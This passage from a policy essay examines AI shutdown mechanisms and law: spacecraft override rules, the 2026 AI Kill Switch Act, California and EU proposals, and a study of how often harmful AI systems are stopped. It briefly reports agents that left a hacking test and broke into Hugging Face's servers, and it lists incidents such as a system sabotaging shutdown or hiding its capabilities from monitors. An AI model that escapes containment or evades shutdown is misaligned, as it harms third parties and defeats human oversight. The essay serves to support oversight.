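The rule sets no time limit. Galaxy 15 stopped transmitting when its battery ran down, but that took 262 days because its solar panels kept charging it. Battery life is a reasonable safeguard for a small satellite without solar panels, which stops transmitting within days or weeks. For a satellite that can recharge, a timer that works without the command receiver would be much better.

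The Code of Federal Regulations' *Space station* sets a more specific requirement for amateur radio satellites, which must be able to stop transmitting by remote command whenever the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, orders it. This gives an outside authority clear power to order a stop, but the command would not work on a satellite with a broken receiver. A rule for remote AI systems could combine the two approaches by requiring both a command route and a timer, with a maximum delay for each.

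When people are on board, they can take control without waiting for a signal from Earth. NASA's human-rating standard for crewed spacecraft requires that the crew be able to manually override higher-level software and automation, except where switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. For example, a crew could not safely take over a manoeuvre that needed corrections faster than a person can make them. Designers have to identify such cases before launch because the crew will have no time to do so in an emergency.

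Unlike a kill switch, an override keeps the function running under human control. The same standard requires that functions whose loss would be catastrophic keep working without communication with Earth. If an AI agent managed a spacecraft's air supply, the crew would need a way to remove the agent while the fans and valves kept running. That is possible only if simpler controls can run the equipment without the agent.

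The standard also gives automated abort as an example of what a crew must be able to override. An automatic system might end a mission because of one faulty sensor, but astronauts who saw that the other instruments were normal could keep the mission going. Controllers on Earth could often make the same judgement about a distant machine, but their order might arrive 22 minutes too late.

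## Who may order a stop and what the law requires

NASA requires designers to decide before launch when a crew may override a spacecraft's automation. US law has no comparable rule for AI systems on Earth, so the company that runs a system usually decides whether to stop it. When the government wanted to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used export controls, which are meant to keep foreigners from getting sensitive technology.

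They were a poor fit. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) notes that the government never published the order or stated its legal basis. An executive order signed a week earlier recognised the risks of advanced AI but did not establish who could halt a deployed system. *Would it even be constitutional to pause AI*, a commentary from the US think tank AEI, finds that the president's emergency powers provide no clear basis for a pause either, and concludes that Congress would probably have to create that basis.

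The June order worked quickly. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. But the order barred only foreign nationals, so a company that could reliably check nationality could have kept serving every American, including any who meant to misuse the model. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

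### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a stop. The department would also write the detailed rules and update the definitions every year through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

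The bill applies to a company only if all of these are true:

- The AI system took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices.
- The company runs the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offers it to others as a service.
- The company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The firm with the invoice agent would be exempt, but the provider of the agent's model might not be. A covered company would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill doesn't define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference.

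The department would also have to consider requiring measures that match the severity of the risk, including throttling the system, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital would benefit most from the last measure. The bill's text only obliges the department to consider this graduated framework, although the sponsors say the bill would establish it.

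The bill sets no reliability figure, no time limit for a shutdown and no schedule of tests, although the department could add them in its rules. Those rules are due 90 days after enactment, and the department's voluntary standards for shutting a system down are due after 180 days, so companies may have to build the switch before there is guidance on how to build it. Companies would also have 30 days to correct a technical defect without breaking the law. This gives them a reason to look for faults, but it also allows a switch to stay broken for up to 30 days.

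### When Homeland Security could order a stop

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
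- A loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The damage threshold is high, though an AI system that caused a loss like Knight Capital's, over $460 million, would have passed it. The loss-of-control test is much broader. If an agent pays an invented supplier because of a forged email, it is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, even if the payment is only $500. The order has to be proportionate, so nobody would shut down a popular model over that payment. But companies have to report every covered incident within 15 days, so the department could receive many reports about minor faults.

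An order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then orders the company to act. The order can require any of the four capabilities.
2. The company preserves the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of how it ran. It also tells users how the order may affect them and confirms that it has complied.
3. The department checks this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or other forensic work.
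4. The Secretary reports the incident and the order to Congress.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a request left unanswered by then counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

Keeping the order in force during an appeal is sensible if the system is dangerous, since a company could otherwise delay a stop by appealing. But a mistaken order might last a week before anyone has to answer the company's objections, and longer if the case goes to court. The duty to preserve the weights limits the damage because the company can restart the model if it wins. However, the bill sets no conditions for lifting an order, so a company that has fixed the fault could get its model back only by persuading the Secretary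 or a judge.

Fines are up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency-order provisions. For a company that earns $500 million a year from a model, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum fine for defying an emergency order would be about 15 times daily revenue. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, the same fine would be only about 15% of daily revenue, and paying it could be cheaper than stopping. The Attorney General could still ask a court to intervene.

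### The bill applied to two cases

The sponsors introduced the bill in July 2026. Their announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), presents it as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and the suspension of Anthropic's models, but the bill's text fits neither case well.

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the test used a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems a company offers to others. An unreleased model also has no revenue from the previous year.

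Homeland Security's one good counterargument would be that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. But the bill doesn't set that condition for "other structured testing", and the argument doesn't apply to the unreleased model.

Even if the bill had applied, the department would have heard too late. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last version it found. A 48-hour deadline would have required a report by 22 July, while that version was still running. To cover such a case, Congress would need to end the testing exemption once an agent reaches somebody else's computers, and to include models that a company uses only internally.

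The Fable 5 case probably falls outside the bill for a different reason. The model did what researchers asked, and nobody had died or lost control of it, so the Secretary would have had no covered incident to act on. This limit on the Secretary's power may be an advantage when a flaw poses little danger, as seems true here, but the next flaw could be more serious.

### Kennedy's bill and Paul's objection

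Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but would let the developer decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

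Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before it imposes broad requirements. He warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study could mean more delay.

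The cost and revenue thresholds in H.R. 9917 address part of Paul's concern by excluding nearly all medical software. But the bill also covers products that incorporate a large model, so a company that earned $500 million from a prescription tool built on one could have to comply. Even a doctor's tool that the bill excludes stops if the model it runs on stops.

His point about haste applies much more to a power to order shutdowns than to a requirement that systems be capable of shutting down. An unused switch does little harm if it is well protected, and Congress can change its specification later. But if the power to order shutdowns is badly defined, the government could halt hospital software on weak evidence. Congress could therefore require the capability now and take longer to set the conditions for using it. Waiting for a study before doing either would leave the government with improvised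 measures such as the June export controls.

### California's proposals

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 53, instead requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), developers have to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so they may not have to report a break-in that hurts nobody.

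Newsom returned to the idea after the summer's incidents. In an executive order of 18 September 2026, he told state officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The order did not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

The resulting report recommends that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and that state officials be able to order an immediate halt. CalMatters describes the state's power as one for cases in which a company refuses to contain a system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Turkish news agency Anadolu, gives the conditions:

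- Officials need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control.
- They have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
- The order takes effect at once, but the developer can ask a court to suspend it.
- Officials lift the order when the imminent danger has passed.
- The state's emergency agency then investigates and updates its safety guidance.

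This design fills two gaps in the federal bill by letting officials act before an incident, if the evidence were strong enough, and by giving the order a defined end. The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The design's weakness is the word "imminent". In the Hugging Face case, officials would have seen a server outage but no obvious catastrophe on 5 July, less than a week before the agents broke in.

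### Prospects in early December 2026

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The company, or Homeland Security after a covered incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Blocked in the Senate without a vote on its merits |
| California's recommendations | The company, or state officials in an emergency | Not binding. They need a bill, which legislators can introduce from 7 December |

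Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of H.R. 9917, wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. President Donald Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 56 Democratic senators, that would require at least 11 Republican votes in the Senate.

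That is possible, since Kennedy and Lieu's co-sponsor are both Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's outlook, lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with support in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. For now, the main federal measure is a voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September. It relies largely on internal and external auditors, and Perez found no provision in it for stopping a system.

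California may move first. Its governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Congress could limit what the state does, though. As introduced, another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that no revised text had followed.

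### Europe's stop button

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in the safety of power and water supplies. It requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt such a system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

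Under Article 14, the provider builds the stop and the organisation that uses the system assigns people to operate it. That organisation must also suspend the system when it has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority may operate the stop, and as Perez explains, regulators' powers concern whether a system, or the general-purpose model it is built on, can be on the market.

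The requirement for a safe state goes further than the US bill, because a provider can't comply just by cutting the power to a walking robot. But the Act gives little guidance on what counts as safe, how quickly the system must halt, or what the overseer should do if it resists. The answers will have to come from technical standards or disputes after something goes wrong.

Few other countries have gone even this far. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, deal with halting a system in operation. Most of the other four apply to the service, for example by requiring a company to stop offering it. Under the Korean law, a minister can recommend that organisations adopt an emergency shutdown, and anyone who receives a request to activate one must comply unless they have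 good cause not to.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also tested whether the missing element is usually the technology or the law. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents, using questions he had fixed in advance about what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set. After he excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

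In 972 of these, or 80%, nobody stopped the system. Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. The others came from companies withdrawing products, officials, courts, and platforms or cloud providers. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something needed for it was missing. In 506 of those, the missing element was legal or institutional authority.

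The 506 cases are 80% of the 632 but only 52% of all the incidents without a stop, so the result does not show that the law is to blame for four out of five failures to stop an AI system. The balance also reverses for the systems that matter most here. The table sorts the same 632 cases first by harm and then by how independently the system acted.

| | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
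| Informational harm, such as fake or defamatory content | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| System that was not an agent | 467 | 71 |
| System that assisted a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agent | 5 | 30 |

In 30 of the 35 cases involving agents, technology was missing. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots. The database also ends before the Hugging Face attack, so it contains very little evidence about agents like the one that pays invoices.

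The legal share depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads on platforms. He counted these as legal gaps because victims lacked a remedy that worked across borders, though he acknowledges that reliably screening such content in advance is not technically feasible. If all 236 informational cases in the first column moved to the second, the legal share would fall from 80% to 43%. This is an extreme test, since many of those cases have nothing to do with deepfakes.

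Other classifications are debatable too. The study counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018 as a stop, but not a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots days after one hit a child. It classifies the COMPAS algorithm, which US courts used to predict reoffending, as a case of missing authority, although Wisconsin's supreme court heard a challenge to it and chose to allow its use. The two AI models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, and the study does not measure agreement on whether the gap was legal or technical. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five.

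The sample also makes stops look rarer than they are, because a stop that prevents harm seldom appears in a database of harms. The study is good evidence that institutions do most of the stopping, and reasonable evidence that victims of fake content or unfair scoring often lack anyone with the power to halt the system. It gives little support for the idea that new legal authority would be enough to stop an autonomous agent. At OpenAI in June, staff had the authority and the means to stop the run but let it continue.

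### Company, regulator or independent body

A company can stop its own model faster than anyone else because it controls the machines. It also knows most about what the system is doing, and it can halt a hosted model in every country at once. But it has an interest in keeping the system running, and under Kennedy's bill, nobody could overrule a company that misjudged an alarm or put its revenue first.

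A regulator does not lose money when a model stops, but it usually depends on the company to tell it that something is wrong. If it hears about an incident weeks later, it can at best stop the next one. In Europe, large developers already have to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and had not disclosed whether it reported the Medicare breach to the EU's AI Office. Unclear wording in the law may be partly responsible.

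Regulators can act quickly when they have staff who understand the technology and a clear legal power. In 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. It could do so because it had decades of experience with aircraft, and no AI regulator yet has comparable experience with AI.

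A government can also abuse the power by halting the models of a company it dislikes, or by threatening to. In June the U.S. government disclosed no specific national-security finding to justify its order against Anthropic. Published reasons and a quick appeal would make such abuse harder. H.R. 9917 requires a report to Congress but doesn't require the Secretary to publish the reasons. It also exempts what companies submit from public-records laws.

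An American order to shut down a model would also stop it in European hospitals, whose governments would have no say, while a European order might not reach a server in Texas. Courts disagree about whether such orders should apply worldwide. Canada's supreme court upheld an order for Google to remove search results worldwide, but the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a similar dispute. Governments that want to halt a system running in several countries will probably need an agreement in advance, because the system could keep running while they negotiate.

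An independent body, such as an outside evaluator with staff inside the company and the power to suspend a run, could avoid both the company's commercial interest and the government's political one. This would be nearly as fast as leaving the decision to the company, provided that the evaluators were on duty at night and could see the monitoring. But someone has to pay the evaluators. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of the independent tester METR told a California hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they can keep working with them. Giving the evaluators their own credentials for the switch also gives attackers another target.

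Giving more people the power to stop a system doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and whose shirt caught in the steps. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders walked past for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. A law on AI agents should therefore name the people who must respond to an alarm as well as those who may.

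Perez proposes requiring a working stop at each place where someone can halt an agent, along with an emergency power to order infrastructure providers, such as cloud companies, to stop one. Such an order would help if the developer refused to act or no longer controlled the system. But a cloud company can see much less of what an agent is doing than the developer can, so it would need to act on someone else's judgement.

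The most practical arrangement is probably to give the company a legal duty to stop a dangerous system, and a regulator the power to intervene if the company doesn't. California's recommendations come close to this. Independent evaluators could have the power to suspend a single run for a few hours while the company and regulator decide what to do, because a mistaken suspension that short would do little harm.

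### Checking that the switch works

A law that requires a shutdown capability achieves little if nobody outside the company tests it. H.R. 9917 provides for an audit after the company confirms that it has carried out an emergency order, which is too late to find a broken switch before it is needed. California recommends independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

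California has begun to build a system of auditors. In September 2026 Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), AB 1405 also sets standards for the auditors' independence. The November report recommends letting the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that are not independent or competent enough. It also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one.

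Past orders against AI companies show why outside checks matter. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The evidence that Everalbum complied was its own sworn statement. Perez notes that outsiders cannot easily confirm that a model has been deleted, because anyone with access can quickly copy the weights.

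A halt is easier to check than a deletion because a running model uses power and answers requests, while a hidden copy on a disk leaves no outward sign. An auditor could order an unannounced stand-down drill, time it, and look for remaining activity in the cloud provider's bills and the bank's records, which the company and its agent don't control.
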